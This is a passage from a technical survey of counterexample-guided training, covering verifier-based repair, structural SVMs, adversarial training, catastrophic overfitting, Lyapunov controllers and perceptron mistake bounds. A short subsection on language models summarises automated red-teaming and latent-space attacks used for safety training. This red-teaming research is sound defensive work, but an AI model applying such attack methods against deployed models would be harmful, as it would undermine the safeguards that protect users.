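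None of the failed repairs took an unusually large number of rounds, so there was no sign of the endless loop that the theory permits. Boetius and colleagues leave the reason open, but their set-up made such a loop unlikely. The solver inside the early-exit verifier stopped only when the satisfaction function fell below a small threshold, which probably screened out the mildest violations. The learner also had to satisfy each constraint with a slack of 0.0001. And nothing forced the verifier's counterexamples to be as unhelpful as those in the proof.

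### Why the first violation is usually faster

The theory measures the number of rounds but not the search effort within each one. In practice, an optimal verifier has to do much more work per round, because it must find a violation and also prove that no other input is worse. On the ACAS Xu networks, ERAN splits the input set into smaller and smaller pieces and checks them in parallel. The early-exit version stops as soon as any piece yields a violation, while the optimal version has to search all of them.

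Either verifier must search exhaustively in the last round to prove that no violation remains. Finding the worst violation also requires an exhaustive search in every earlier round, which produces a proof about a candidate that the learner is about to replace. Suppose an exhaustive search takes ten minutes and finding any violation takes one. A loop that needs three corrections from worst violations takes 40 minutes, because it runs four exhaustive searches, including the final check. A loop that needs eight corrections from the first violations found takes 18 minutes, eight to find them and ten for the final check.

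A falsifier can make the early rounds even faster. Boetius and colleagues also repaired the digit classifier by searching for violations with projected gradient descent from ten random starting points, using the early-exit verifier only when this search found none. This was the fastest method in 70% of the repairs. The early-exit verifier alone was fastest in 26%, and the optimal verifier never was. The gradient search took about a tenth of the early-exit verifier's time, and it could find more severe violations, probably because it keeps decreasing the satisfaction function after the value has passed zero. It therefore sometimes saved rounds, as an optimal verifier does, but in a small fraction of the time.

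A fast falsifier doesn't always help. On the ACAS Xu networks, the gradient search generally found no counterexamples. Another falsifier, SpecAttack, was about ten times as fast as the early-exit verifier there, but it sped up the whole repair by less than that. Some repairs needed more rounds with it, and in some the verifier's final checks became slower. SpecAttack's running time also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This is no problem for the five inputs of the ACAS Xu networks, but on the digit pictures SpecAttack was no faster than the verifier and tended to find milder violations.

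Mutapcic and Boyd had recommended a similar division of work. In a test problem with 50 variables and 100 constraints, they replaced the exact search for the worst case with one that aimed for only 10% accuracy. The loop still converged, though more slowly. An approximate search underestimates the worst violation, so it can end the loop too soon. They therefore suggested putting the most effort into the check that decides whether to stop.

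For a system that acts over time, even measuring the severity of one violation can take a lot of computation. Boetius and Leue consider agents trained by reinforcement learning, where a counterexample is a starting state from which the agent eventually reaches an unsafe state. The severity depends on the least safe state in the run, so training would require simulating the whole run for every adjustment to the agent. They propose training a second model, a *safety critic*, to predict the severity from the starting state.

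The critic can be wrong too. If it rates a known counterexample as safe, the learner has nothing to correct, so Boetius and Leue's algorithm first retrains the critic to recognise the counterexamples and then changes the agent. The algorithm can also loop, because once the agent has changed, the critic may no longer recognise the original agent as unsafe, and the learner may then change the agent back. They suggest keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data to prevent this, but they haven't tested the algorithm.

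### Structural support vector machines

In some problems, finding the worst violation takes little computation. Structural support vector machines, for example, choose among a huge number of possible outputs, such as all the ways to parse a sentence. The model gives each output $y$ for an input $x$ a score $w \cdot \Psi(x, y)$, where $\Psi$ is a list of features and $w$ contains the learned weights, and it predicts the output with the highest score. Training requires the correct output to score higher than every wrong one by a margin that is larger for worse mistakes. Each wrong output adds a constraint, so there are far too many constraints to write down.

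Joachims, Finley and Yu, in *Cutting-Plane Training of Structural SVMs*, train these models by adding the most violated constraint in each round. They combine the training examples, so that each constraint picks one output $\bar{y}_i$ for every example $i$, and all the constraints share a single allowance $\xi$ for errors:

$$\min_{w,\ \xi \ge 0} \ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\xi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w \cdot \left[\Psi(x_i, y_i) - \Psi(x_i, \bar{y}_i)\right] \ \ge\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Delta(y_i, \bar{y}_i) - \xi$$

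Here $n$ is the number of examples, $\Delta$ measures how bad a mistake is, and $C$ sets how much errors count. To find the most violated constraint, the searcher picks the output with the highest sum of score and $\Delta$ for each example. This is nearly the same as making a prediction, and the same algorithm can often do both. So finding the worst violation takes about as much work as running the model once on each example, whereas for a neural network it takes an exhaustive search.

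The loop stops when no constraint is violated by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Joachims and colleagues prove that this happens within

$$\left\lceil \log_2 \frac{\Delta_{\max}}{4R^2C} \right\rceil + \left\lceil \frac{16R^2C}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

rounds, where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest possible value of $\Delta$ and $R$ limits how much the features of two outputs can differ. Neither the number of training examples nor the number of possible outputs appears in the bound. If $R$, $C$ and $\Delta_{\max}$ are all 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, it allows about 1,600 rounds.

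In the proof, each new constraint raises the minimum of the learner's problem, but the minimum cannot exceed $C\Delta_{\max}$, because setting all the weights to zero and $\xi$ to $\Delta_{\max}$ satisfies every constraint. A constraint violated by $\gamma$ raises the minimum by at least $\gamma^2/8R^2$, or by $C\gamma/2$ if that is smaller. If the searcher could return any constraint violated by more than $\varepsilon$, each round might raise the minimum by as little as $\varepsilon^2/8R^2$, and the bound in the example would be 80,000 rounds. Returning the worst constraint gives a better bound because some constraint must be violated by a lot while the minimum is far below its final value. The early rounds therefore raise the minimum quickly, and the bound grows with $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

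Improvement in every round isn't enough for a loop to end. *∝SVM for learning with label proportions* (2013), which uses a related method, notes that any violated constraint still improves the objective. But the endless sequence in the one-parameter example also improved $\theta$ every time, by amounts that added up to only $1/2$.

The worst violation is also not always larger than the others. Joachims and colleagues describe a problem with a single training example and infinitely many wrong classes. After the learner adds $k$ constraints, every remaining one is violated by exactly $1/(k+1)$, so choosing the worst is no better than choosing any other. Reaching a tolerance of 0.01 takes about 100 rounds, and with no tolerance the loop would never end. Their experiments were far from this extreme. The learner typically kept fewer than a few hundred constraints, even with millions of features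 and hundreds of thousands of examples.

Sometimes even this search is too hard, for example when the right label for each part of the output depends on the labels of all the others. *Training Structural SVMs When Exact Inference Is Intractable* (Finley and Joachims, 2008) compares two kinds of approximation. A greedy search considers only some of the possible outputs, so like a falsifier it can miss a violated constraint and stop the loop too early. A relaxation considers all the possible outputs and also some that can't occur, such as a label that is half one thing and half another. It may add constraints that aren't in the specification, but if it finds no violation, none of the real constraints is violated. In the paper, relaxations had theoretical advantages over greedy searches and also performed better in experiments.

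## How severity should change during gradient training

Some loops that search for the worst violation are guaranteed to end, but the guarantee assumes that the learner keeps every counterexample and satisfies all of them before the next search. In adversarial training, the learner instead takes one small step on each batch of altered images and then discards them. A counterexample helps only through the direction of that step, and the worst input doesn't always give the best direction. If the network is far from handling an input correctly, a step towards correcting it can spoil other answers that were right or nearly right, and the learner keeps no earlier constraints to prevent this.

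Forgetting can keep the loop from settling even if the learner refits completely. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that a linear classifier and an attacker may never converge when they take turns choosing the best response to the other's last move. This can happen even though the game has exactly one stable pair of moves and the classifier in that pair is robust.

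### Danskin's theorem

For a single image, let $g(\theta, \delta)$ be the loss with parameters $\theta$ and alteration $\delta$, and let $\phi(\theta)$ be the highest loss that any permitted alteration can cause. The learner wants to lower $\phi$. Danskin's theorem, which Mądry and colleagues use to justify their method, gives the rate at which $\phi$ changes when the parameters move in a direction $h$:

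$$\phi'(\theta, h) = \max_{\delta \in \delta^*(\theta)} h \cdot \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta)$$

Here $\delta^*(\theta)$ is the set of alterations that give the highest loss. If there is only one, the gradient of $\phi$ is the gradient of the loss at that alteration. The learner can then treat the altered image as an ordinary training image, and a small enough step against the gradient lowers the highest loss.

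Mądry and colleagues concluded that a gradient descent step computed on any worst alteration lowers the worst loss, $\phi$, if the gradient is non-zero, even when several alterations tie for worst. Their proof shows that $\phi$ rises in the direction of the gradient, and they infer that it falls in the opposite direction. But a tie can put a kink in $\phi$, and a function can rise in both directions from a kink. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step raises the worst loss whatever the learning rate.

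Suppose, for example, that a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, both zero, and there are two permitted alterations, with losses $1 + a + 2b$ and $1 + a - 2b$. Both losses are 1. The gradient of the first loss is $(1, 2)$, so a step on that loss with a learning rate of 0.1 gives $a = -0.1$ and $b = -0.2$. The first loss falls to 0.5, but the worst loss rises to 1.3 because the second loss has increased. Changing only $a$ to −0.1 would have lowered both to 0.9. Exact ties may be rare, but near ties cause the same problem. If the first loss had started at 1.01, the worst loss would still have risen to 1.3, and only a learning rate below about 0.003 would have lowered it.

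The best direction depends on all the worst alterations, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, so Latorre and colleagues compute each step from several alterations at once. In experiments in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, this made robustness rise faster early in training for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a common way of rescaling the values inside a network). For ReLU networks with batch normalisation, training on a single PGD attack per image still did better, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why. The corollary is wrong, but nobody knows how much the error matters for the networks that people usually train.

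Training neural networks with PGD also breaks two of the theorem's assumptions. The first is that the gradient changes continuously with the parameters, which ReLU neurons prevent. Mądry and colleagues reply that the discontinuities are so sparse that training should never land on one. The second is that the alteration is the worst possible, while PGD finds only a local maximum. They reply that a local maximum is the worst alteration within some smaller set, so the step still makes progress against an attacker restricted to that set. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem that allows discontinuous gradients but still requires one exact maximum. It includes an example in which the gradient at a lesser maximum is zero, so the parameters stop changing.

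Even a good direction for each image can be hard to follow, because the learner averages the directions over a batch. In *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues find that adversarial training produces larger and more variable gradients than ordinary training, which slows the usual optimiser.

### Friendly Adversarial Training

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, propose training on mild violations. They argue that a full attack can push the network's internal representation of a cat picture into the middle of its representations of unaltered dog pictures. The network then has to separate pictures that it represents in nearly the same way. To illustrate this, they trained a small network on two classes of photograph and plotted the outputs of a late layer. The classes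 were clearly separate for unaltered photographs and heavily mixed after a 20-step attack. There was little mixing when the attack stopped at the first wrong answer.

For a picture $x$ with correct label $y$, their *Friendly Adversarial Training* looks for

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{x' \in B_\varepsilon[x]} \ell(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell(f(x'), y) - \min_{y'} \ell(f(x'), y') \ge \rho$$

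where $B_\varepsilon[x]$ contains the permitted alterations, $f$ is the network and $\ell$ is the loss. The second term in the constraint is the loss for whichever label the network prefers. The constraint therefore requires the network to prefer a wrong label with at least a certain confidence, set by $\rho$. Among the alterations that qualify, the searcher picks the one with the lowest loss.

Suppose $\rho = 0.1$ and three permitted alterations of a cat photograph lead the network to give "cat" a probability of 0.60, 0.45 and 0.05, with the rest going to "dog". The first is not a violation. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, the loss for "cat" exceeds the loss for "dog" by 0.20 for the second and 2.94 for the third, so both differences are above $\rho$. Standard adversarial training uses the third, while the friendly version uses the second. If no alteration makes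 the network misclassify the photograph, both versions use the one with the highest loss.

Zhang and colleagues justify the objective with an upper bound on the share of pictures that the model misclassifies under some permitted alteration. Each such picture counts once, however severe the failure, so a mild violation is enough for the bound. The bound doesn't show that gradient steps will reduce the share. Requiring confidence $\rho$ is similar to the severity threshold that would stop the endless sequence of ever milder violations in the one-parameter example, but it gives no such guarantee with gradient steps.

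Finding the exact minimum would take too much computation, so in practice PGD is stopped early. The attack ends $\tau$ steps after the network first gives a wrong answer, or after $K$ steps in total, whichever comes first. With $\tau = K$ this is ordinary PGD, and with $\tau = 0$ the attack ends at the first wrong answer. As $\tau$ increased, accuracy on unaltered photographs kept falling, while accuracy under attack levelled off at about $\tau = 2$.

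Early stopping saves computation and gradually makes the training images harder without a preset schedule, because PGD needs more steps to find a wrong answer as the network becomes more robust. It also let Zhang and colleagues train with larger permitted changes. With standard training, robust accuracy dropped sharply once the limit per pixel exceeded about 0.06, or 15/255. The friendly version maintained robust accuracy better, although with $\tau = 3$ it also declined beyond 0.09.

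### The First-Order Stationary Condition

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, control how thoroughly the searcher searches. Their *First-Order Stationary Condition*, or FOSC, measures how far an attack is from finished. For an altered picture $x^k$ it is

$$c(x^k) = \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \left\langle x - x^k,\ \nabla_x f(\theta, x^k) \right\rangle = \varepsilon \left\| \nabla_x f(\theta, x^k) \right\|_1 - \left\langle x^k - x^0,\ \nabla_x f(\theta, x^k) \right\rangle$$

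Here $x^0$ is the original picture, $\mathcal{X}$ contains the pictures that differ from it by at most $\varepsilon$ at every pixel, and $f$ now stands for the loss. The angle brackets multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add the results, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute values. FOSC is the most the loss could still rise within $\mathcal{X}$ if it kept rising at its current rate. A value of zero means the attack can't improve by following the gradient.

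For example, take a picture with two pixels, where each pixel can be altered by at most 1 and the gradient is $(3, -2)$. The best alteration is $(1, -1)$, for which FOSC is $5 - 5 = 0$. For $(1, 0.5)$, FOSC is $5 - 2 = 3$, because changing the second pixel's alteration from 0.5 to −1 would raise the loss by another 3.

FOSC measures the quality of the search, not severity. It can be zero for a picture that the network still labels correctly. It is also zero wherever the gradient is zero, so an attack stuck on a flat part of the loss can have a FOSC of zero even when worse alterations exist elsewhere. In tests on photographs, however, Wang and colleagues found that altered pictures with lower FOSC had higher losses on average and fooled the network more often.

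Wang and colleagues then measured how FOSC changed as a small network trained for 120 epochs, or passes through the data. PGD reached much lower values at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, so nearly optimal attacks were easiest to find when the network had learned least. The researchers suspected that the network was overfitting to these early attacks. To test this, they replaced PGD in the first 20 epochs with the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which changes each pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in a single step. The final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout.

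Thorough attacks mattered late in training. When Wang and colleagues varied PGD's step size, the most robust networks were those whose last-epoch attacks had converged best, with FOSC values closest to zero. The losses in that epoch were almost the same for every step size, so the loss alone wouldn't have shown the difference.

Their *dynamic* schedule therefore sets a FOSC threshold for each epoch and stops the attack on a picture once the picture's FOSC falls below it. The threshold falls linearly from 0.5 to zero at epoch 100. On the small network, accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack rose from 40.02% to 42.40%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs rose from 66.31% to 72.17%. On handwritten digits, accuracy against the same attack rose by less than one percentage point.

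Wang and colleagues also prove that training approaches a point where the gradient of the worst-case loss is small. But they assume that the loss around each picture has a single peak within the permitted set, which removes the problem of ties. The remaining error in their bound shrinks as the attacks become more precise, so the theorem supports thorough attacks but doesn't explain why weaker ones help at the start. They conjecture that very hard examples may stop a network from learning simple, general features early in training.

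### How the results held up

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods using a large network and small colour photographs. Attacks at test time could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The C&W attack uses PGD on a different loss, based on the gap between the network's scores.

| Training method | Unaltered | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
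| Number of attack steps rises over time | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Dynamic FOSC schedule | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |
| Friendly, training limit 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly, training limit 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

With the same limit as standard training, the friendly version gained two points on unaltered photographs and almost nothing under attack. Its robustness improved only when the training limit doubled. The dynamic schedule gained 2.9 points against PGD but only half a point against C&W. Zhang and colleagues took the first three rows from Wang and colleagues' paper instead of retraining those networks, which makes small differences hard to interpret. Pang, Yang and colleagues found in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) that a slight change in weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, could lower robust accuracy by more than seven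 points.

Pang and colleagues retrained the early-stopping method with the same settings as standard adversarial training. They tested both with AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). AutoAttack runs four attacks on each picture and counts the model as fooled if any succeeds. For almost all of the roughly 50 published models in that paper, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original evaluation. Pang and colleagues tried three schedules for raising $\tau$, and three for raising the pixel limit from zero over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs.

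| Training method | Unaltered | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Early-stopped attacks | 85.67–86.56% | 52.65–53.22% | 45.96–46.60% |
| Growing pixel limit | 82.64–82.78% | 53.27–53.65% | 48.17–48.48% |

Early stopping lowered accuracy by less than a point against PGD but by about two to two and a half points against AutoAttack. In this fairer comparison, Zhang and colleagues' method gained accuracy on ordinary pictures but lost some robustness, which may still be worthwhile for some uses. They had concluded that a network can be robust without losing ordinary accuracy. Gradually raising the pixel limit, a simple curriculum, made almost no difference. Pang and colleagues didn't test the FOSC schedule, so its small advantage hasn't been checked in this way.

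### Catastrophic overfitting

If the attacks stay weak throughout training, the result can be much worse than a loss of two points. Mądry and colleagues trained a network only on FGSM attacks. It correctly labelled 87.4% of unaltered photographs and 90.9% of those altered by FGSM, but none of those altered by a seven-step PGD attack. A network of the same design trained on PGD correctly labelled 47.1% of the PGD-altered photographs.

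This failure, *catastrophic overfitting*, can happen suddenly. In one run in Pan's *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Saving the network more often showed that the collapse took about 75 batches. The network kept resisting FGSM, and its accuracy on unaltered photographs rose, so nothing in the training loop indicated a problem. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes this sudden collapse from a slower decline that also occurs in adversarial training.

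After the collapse, FGSM no longer works as an attack. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (Gui, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) examined the training photographs that a collapsed network got wrong before any alteration. The network got most of them right after FGSM altered them. FGSM was supposed to raise the loss but was lowering it, so the network was in effect training on harmless pictures.

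Pan explains why training doesn't recover from the collapse. During the collapse, a running average of the network's recent weights remained robust, and Pan compared it with the current weights. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness but changed the training loss by at most 7.5%. Because the loss was nearly flat in that direction, its gradient did little to move the weights back toward the average. Other explanations remain possible. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to react to a hidden trigger.

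Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) prove in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* that, if the network is wide enough, adversarial training with any attack algorithm makes the loss under that same algorithm small. A network trained with FGSM could therefore satisfy the theorem while resisting no other attack. The required width is also unrealistic. Ignoring constant factors, a network with eight layers would need more than $10^{21}$ neurons per layer to reach an error of 0.1.

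The collapse is not evidence against mild counterexamples in general. Zhang and colleagues' attack keeps taking steps until it finds a wrong answer or reaches its limit, so the mild violations it returns are real. FGSM stops after one step whether or not it has found a wrong answer, and training can make that one step useless. A short period of FGSM at the start may be safe because thorough attacks follow. Wang and colleagues switched to PGD after 20 epochs, and Pan's networks collapsed at epochs 19 to 21. But the networks were different, and the run that Gui and colleagues describe, in which FGSM began from random points, lasted until epoch 91. There is therefore no general safe period.

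Pan's remedy is to keep training with the fast attack and check the network with a stronger one. After each epoch, ten-step PGD tests the network on held-out images. If accuracy has dropped too far below its best value, the training program resets the weights to their running average. Pan combined this with a single-step method that otherwise collapsed in half of its runs on small colour photographs. With the resets, none of four runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. On a dataset with 100 classes, the method beat the multi-step reference by 0.25 points with roughly half the computation. The resets did not fix plain FGSM training, where the running average drifts along with the weights.

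The attack used to check robustness has to be strong enough to expose failures. In Pan's experiments, robust accuracy measured with a three-step PGD attack with small steps rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was defeating the network.

### A working controller first

Loops that train controllers on counterexamples have a similar problem at the start. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling and Iterative Domain Expansion*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train a controller together with a Lyapunov function, which proves that the system settles at its target. They note that many earlier methods search for counterexamples from the start. If the initial controller isn't good, the learner can't eliminate the counterexamples, and they accumulate until training fails.

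The first stage therefore produces a controller that mostly works. It trains on states both inside and outside the current estimate of the *region of attraction*, the set of states from which the system reaches its target. It mixes them because training only on outside states could shrink the estimate towards the target, and training only on inside states would not push it to grow. The training area starts small and grows as simulated runs reach new states. The gradient search for states that violate the Lyapunov condition begins only in the second stage. Training then corrects these violations, while an extra loss term keeps the Lyapunov function close to its earlier shape.

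Li and colleagues removed parts of this procedure to see which ones mattered, testing on a cart balancing a pole and a drone moving in two dimensions. The table gives the share of training runs that succeeded under each of three checks. The first simulates the system from sampled starting states to test whether it settles. The second uses a gradient attack to search for violations. The third is a formal proof, which was feasible only for the cart.

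| Training | Simulation | Gradient attack | Formal proof (cart) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample stage only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages, random states in the first | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The simulation and the gradient attack gave the same results for both systems. Controllers needed counterexamples to pass the stricter checks, but counterexamples didn't help without a good start. The third row shows that a first stage isn't enough, because the choice of training states matters too. The experiment doesn't compare mild counterexamples with severe ones, so it supports delaying the search for counterexamples more than weakening it. For a drone with 12 state variables, even a long second stage left violations that a more thorough gradient attack could find.

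### Language models

In automated red-teaming, the attacking model also needs a suitable starting point. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that an attacker learned nothing when it trained directly against a strong target, and that the order of targets largely determined its eventual success. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, so a defending model likewise gets no useful signal from attacks it never resists. Training both together, as Wallace and colleagues do, can raise the difficulty gradually, provided neither gets too far ahead.

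*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) varies the strength of attacks on the defender more directly. Its attacks use PGD to change the values inside the network instead of the words in the prompt, and a radius limits the size of the change. A larger radius during training led to a lower attack success rate afterwards, with little gain beyond a radius of 1. This differs from Wang and colleagues' experiment, where early PGD attacks made the defender weaker. One likely reason is that Qwen3-8B, the model in this test, had already finished its ordinary training, whereas Wang and colleagues' image classifiers started from random parameters. The radius stayed fixed during each run, so the experiment doesn't show whether raising it gradually would work better.

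## Margin from the boundary and slack in the correction

Friendly adversarial training stops its attack soon after the network's first wrong answer, so its counterexamples tend to lie close to the boundary between right and wrong answers. Researchers use the word "margin" for this distance and for two other quantities. Here, *margin* means only an input's distance from the boundary in input space. The second quantity is the confidence of a wrong answer, which friendly training controls with its threshold $\rho$ and which is a form of severity. The third is *slack*, the extra amount by which the corrected model must satisfy the specification at a counterexample.

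The one-parameter model, which outputs $\theta - x$ and must not go negative for any $x$ from 0 to 1, shows how margin differs from severity. With $\theta = 0.3$, the input $x = 0.5$ has a margin of 0.2 and a severity of 0.2. If we multiply the output by ten, the severity rises to 2, but the boundary stays at $x = 0.3$ and the margin stays at 0.2. With a slack of 0.1, the correction would now move $\theta$ only 0.01 past the counterexample instead of 0.1.

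### What slack does in the one-parameter example

Without slack, this loop can run forever on counterexamples that increase towards $1/2$. If each correction must instead hold by $\delta$, meaning that $\theta - x \ge \delta$ at every counterexample $x$, the learner proposes $\theta = x + \delta$, which is right for every input up to $x + \delta$. The next counterexample therefore exceeds the previous one by more than $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the first counterexample lies above 0, the second above 0.1 and the tenth above 0.9. An eleventh would have to lie above 1, so there can be at most ten.

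In the endless sequence, the correction at $1/6$ now gives $\theta \approx 0.267$, so the next member, $1/4$, is no longer a violation. The correction at $3/10$ gives $\theta = 0.4$. The next violation is $9/22$, and correcting there raises $\theta$ to about 0.509, above every member of the sequence.

Slack can make the final parameter worse. The best answer is $\theta = 1$, but the loop may stop anywhere from 1 to 1.1. If the verifier returns the worst violation, $x = 1$, the loop ends after one correction with $\theta$ at 1.1, the top of that range. A smaller slack limits this error but permits more corrections. With $\delta = 0.01$, the final parameter is at most 0.01 too high, but there may be 100 corrections. The slack of 0.0001 that Boetius and colleagues used would permit 10,000 corrections here.

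Slack can also make a solvable problem unsolvable. If $\theta$ could not exceed 1.05, $\theta = 1$ would still be correct, but no candidate would satisfy the constraint at $x = 1$ with a slack of 0.1. The learner would report failure even though a correct model exists.

Mutapcic and Boyd's argument that failed candidates must lie a minimum distance apart also applies when corrections require slack. The satisfaction function is below zero for a failed candidate at its counterexample and at least $\delta$ there for every later candidate, so the two candidates are more than $\delta/G$ apart, where $G$ again limits how fast the function changes with the parameters. If the inputs and parameters are bounded, a loop that repairs a ReLU network must therefore end, whichever violations the verifier returns. It ends either with a network that meets the specification everywhere or with constraints that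 the learner can't satisfy with the required slack. The limit on the number of rounds is as impractically large as before.

### The perceptron

The one-parameter learner needs slack because it moves only as far as its constraints force it to. The *perceptron*, a linear classifier that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, instead takes one step per counterexample, as adversarial training does, and that step may not fix the mistake. An input $x$ is a list of numbers with a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and the model predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$, where $w$ contains the weights. A counterexample is an input for which $y(w \cdot x) \le 0$. The learner replaces $w$ with $w + yx$ and then discards the example.

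The number of corrections still has a limit, which Novikoff proved in 1962 and *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (2013) restates. Suppose no input is longer than $R$, and some weights $w^*$ classify every example correctly with a margin of at least $\gamma$. Then the perceptron makes at most $(R/\gamma)^2$ corrections.

The proof, which also appears in *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026), follows two quantities as the weights change. Scale $w^*$ to length 1 and start from $w = 0$. Each correction adds $yx$ to $w$, which raises $w^* \cdot w$ by at least $\gamma$, so after $T$ corrections $w^* \cdot w \ge T\gamma$. The squared length of $w$ becomes

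$$\|w + yx\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + 2y(w \cdot x) + \|x\|^2 \le \|w\|^2 + R^2$$

because the middle term is never positive on a mistake. After $T$ corrections, the length of $w$ is therefore at most $\sqrt{T}R$. Since $w^*$ has length 1, $w^* \cdot w$ can't exceed the length of $w$, so

$$T\gamma \le w^* \cdot w \le \|w\| \le \sqrt{T}\,R \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \le \left(\frac{R}{\gamma}\right)^2$$

With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the limit is 100 corrections. It doesn't depend on the number of examples or weights, and it holds even if a hostile searcher picks every counterexample. A margin in the problem thus makes any sequence of counterexamples finite, provided the learner uses the margin.

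The one-parameter problem has this kind of room, because $\theta = 2$ satisfies the specification everywhere by at least 1. The loop without slack can run forever only because the learner picks the smallest $|\theta|$ its constraints allow, which lies on their boundary. If it raised $\theta$ by 0.1 after every counterexample, ten corrections would always be enough.

A perceptron can also use slack. The version in the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also corrects right answers that are too close to the boundary, with $y(w \cdot x)$ below 1. The middle term in the proof can then be as large as 2, so the limit becomes $(2 + R^2)/\gamma^2$, or 300 corrections in the example. In return, the final classifier has a guaranteed margin. The same two quantities limit the final length of $w$ to $(2 + R^2)/\gamma$, so every example lies at least $\gamma/(2 + R^2)$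 from the boundary. With $R = 1$, this guaranteed margin is a third of the best possible margin.

If no classifier separates the examples, the guarantee disappears. *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins* (2026) gives the corresponding bound for a perceptron with several classes:

$$M \le L + \frac{2R^2}{\gamma^2} + \sqrt{\frac{2LR^2}{\gamma^2}}$$

Here $L$ is the sum, over all examples, of how far a fixed comparison classifier falls short of the margin $\gamma$, as a fraction of $\gamma$. If $L$ is zero, the bound is 200 mistakes with the values above. If the classifier falls short by an average of 5% of $\gamma$ per example, the bound is about 1,000 mistakes for 10,000 examples and 6,200 for 100,000. A single wrong label can make the data inseparable, which is another reason to check that counterexamples are genuine.

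A small margin costs far more in networks with two layers, for which Daniely and colleagues' bound grows as $1/\gamma^{10}$ instead of $1/\gamma^2$.

### Cutting away the volume of candidates

A learner can learn from far fewer counterexamples if it keeps them all and chooses its proposals well. Suppose the parameters that satisfy any one constraint form a convex set, as they do when the satisfaction function is linear in the parameters. A counterexample then cuts the space of candidates with a flat surface, and everything on the failed candidate's side is wrong. If the learner always proposes the centre of gravity of the remaining region, each cut leaves at most $1 - 1/e$ of the volume, about 63%. This method is the continuous counterpart of the halving algorithm, and both work with any counterexample the searcher returns.

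The volume alone could shrink forever, so the argument also needs room around the right answer. Suppose the search starts in a ball of radius $R$, which contains a smaller ball of radius $r$ whose members all meet the specification. No genuine counterexample can remove any part of the smaller ball. In $n$ dimensions it occupies $(r/R)^n$ of the original volume, and $k$ cuts leave at most $(1 - 1/e)^k$, so

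$$k \le \frac{n \ln(R/r)}{-\ln(1 - 1/e)} \approx 2.18\, n \ln\frac{R}{r}$$

For ten parameters and $R/r = 1{,}000$, this is about 151 counterexamples. Making the small ball another thousand times smaller only doubles the number.

With one parameter, the centre of gravity is the midpoint. If we know that $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1.1, the learner in the running example proposes 0.55, then at least 0.825, then at least 0.9625. Its fourth proposal is at least 1.03, which is correct, so three counterexamples are enough. However, the learner no longer looks for the smallest $\theta$.

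If perceptron weights of length 1 classify every example with margin $\gamma$, changing them by less than $\gamma/R$ can't change any answer, so they are at the centre of a ball of correct candidates. For $R/\gamma = 1{,}000$ and ten weights, the perceptron may need a million corrections, while the centre-of-gravity method needs about 151. With a million weights, the perceptron's limit is still a million, but the centre-of-gravity method's volume bound grows to 15 million. The volume bound doesn't apply to neural networks, because the parameters that satisfy one constraint generally don't form a convex set.

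### Learning Lyapunov functions by cuts

*Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, 2018) applies the volume argument to control systems. A *control Lyapunov function* assigns each state an energy-like number that some control input can always lower. The candidate functions have the form $V_c(x) = \sum_j c_j g_j(x)$, where the $g_j$ are fixed terms such as $x_1^2$ or $x_1x_2$, and the learner chooses the coefficients $c_j$.

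The condition that some input works is not convex in the coefficients, because different coefficients may need different inputs. The learner therefore asks a *demonstrator*, an existing controller that plans ahead by simulation, which input $u$ it would use in the counterexample state $x$. The counterexample then adds two constraints that are linear in $c$:

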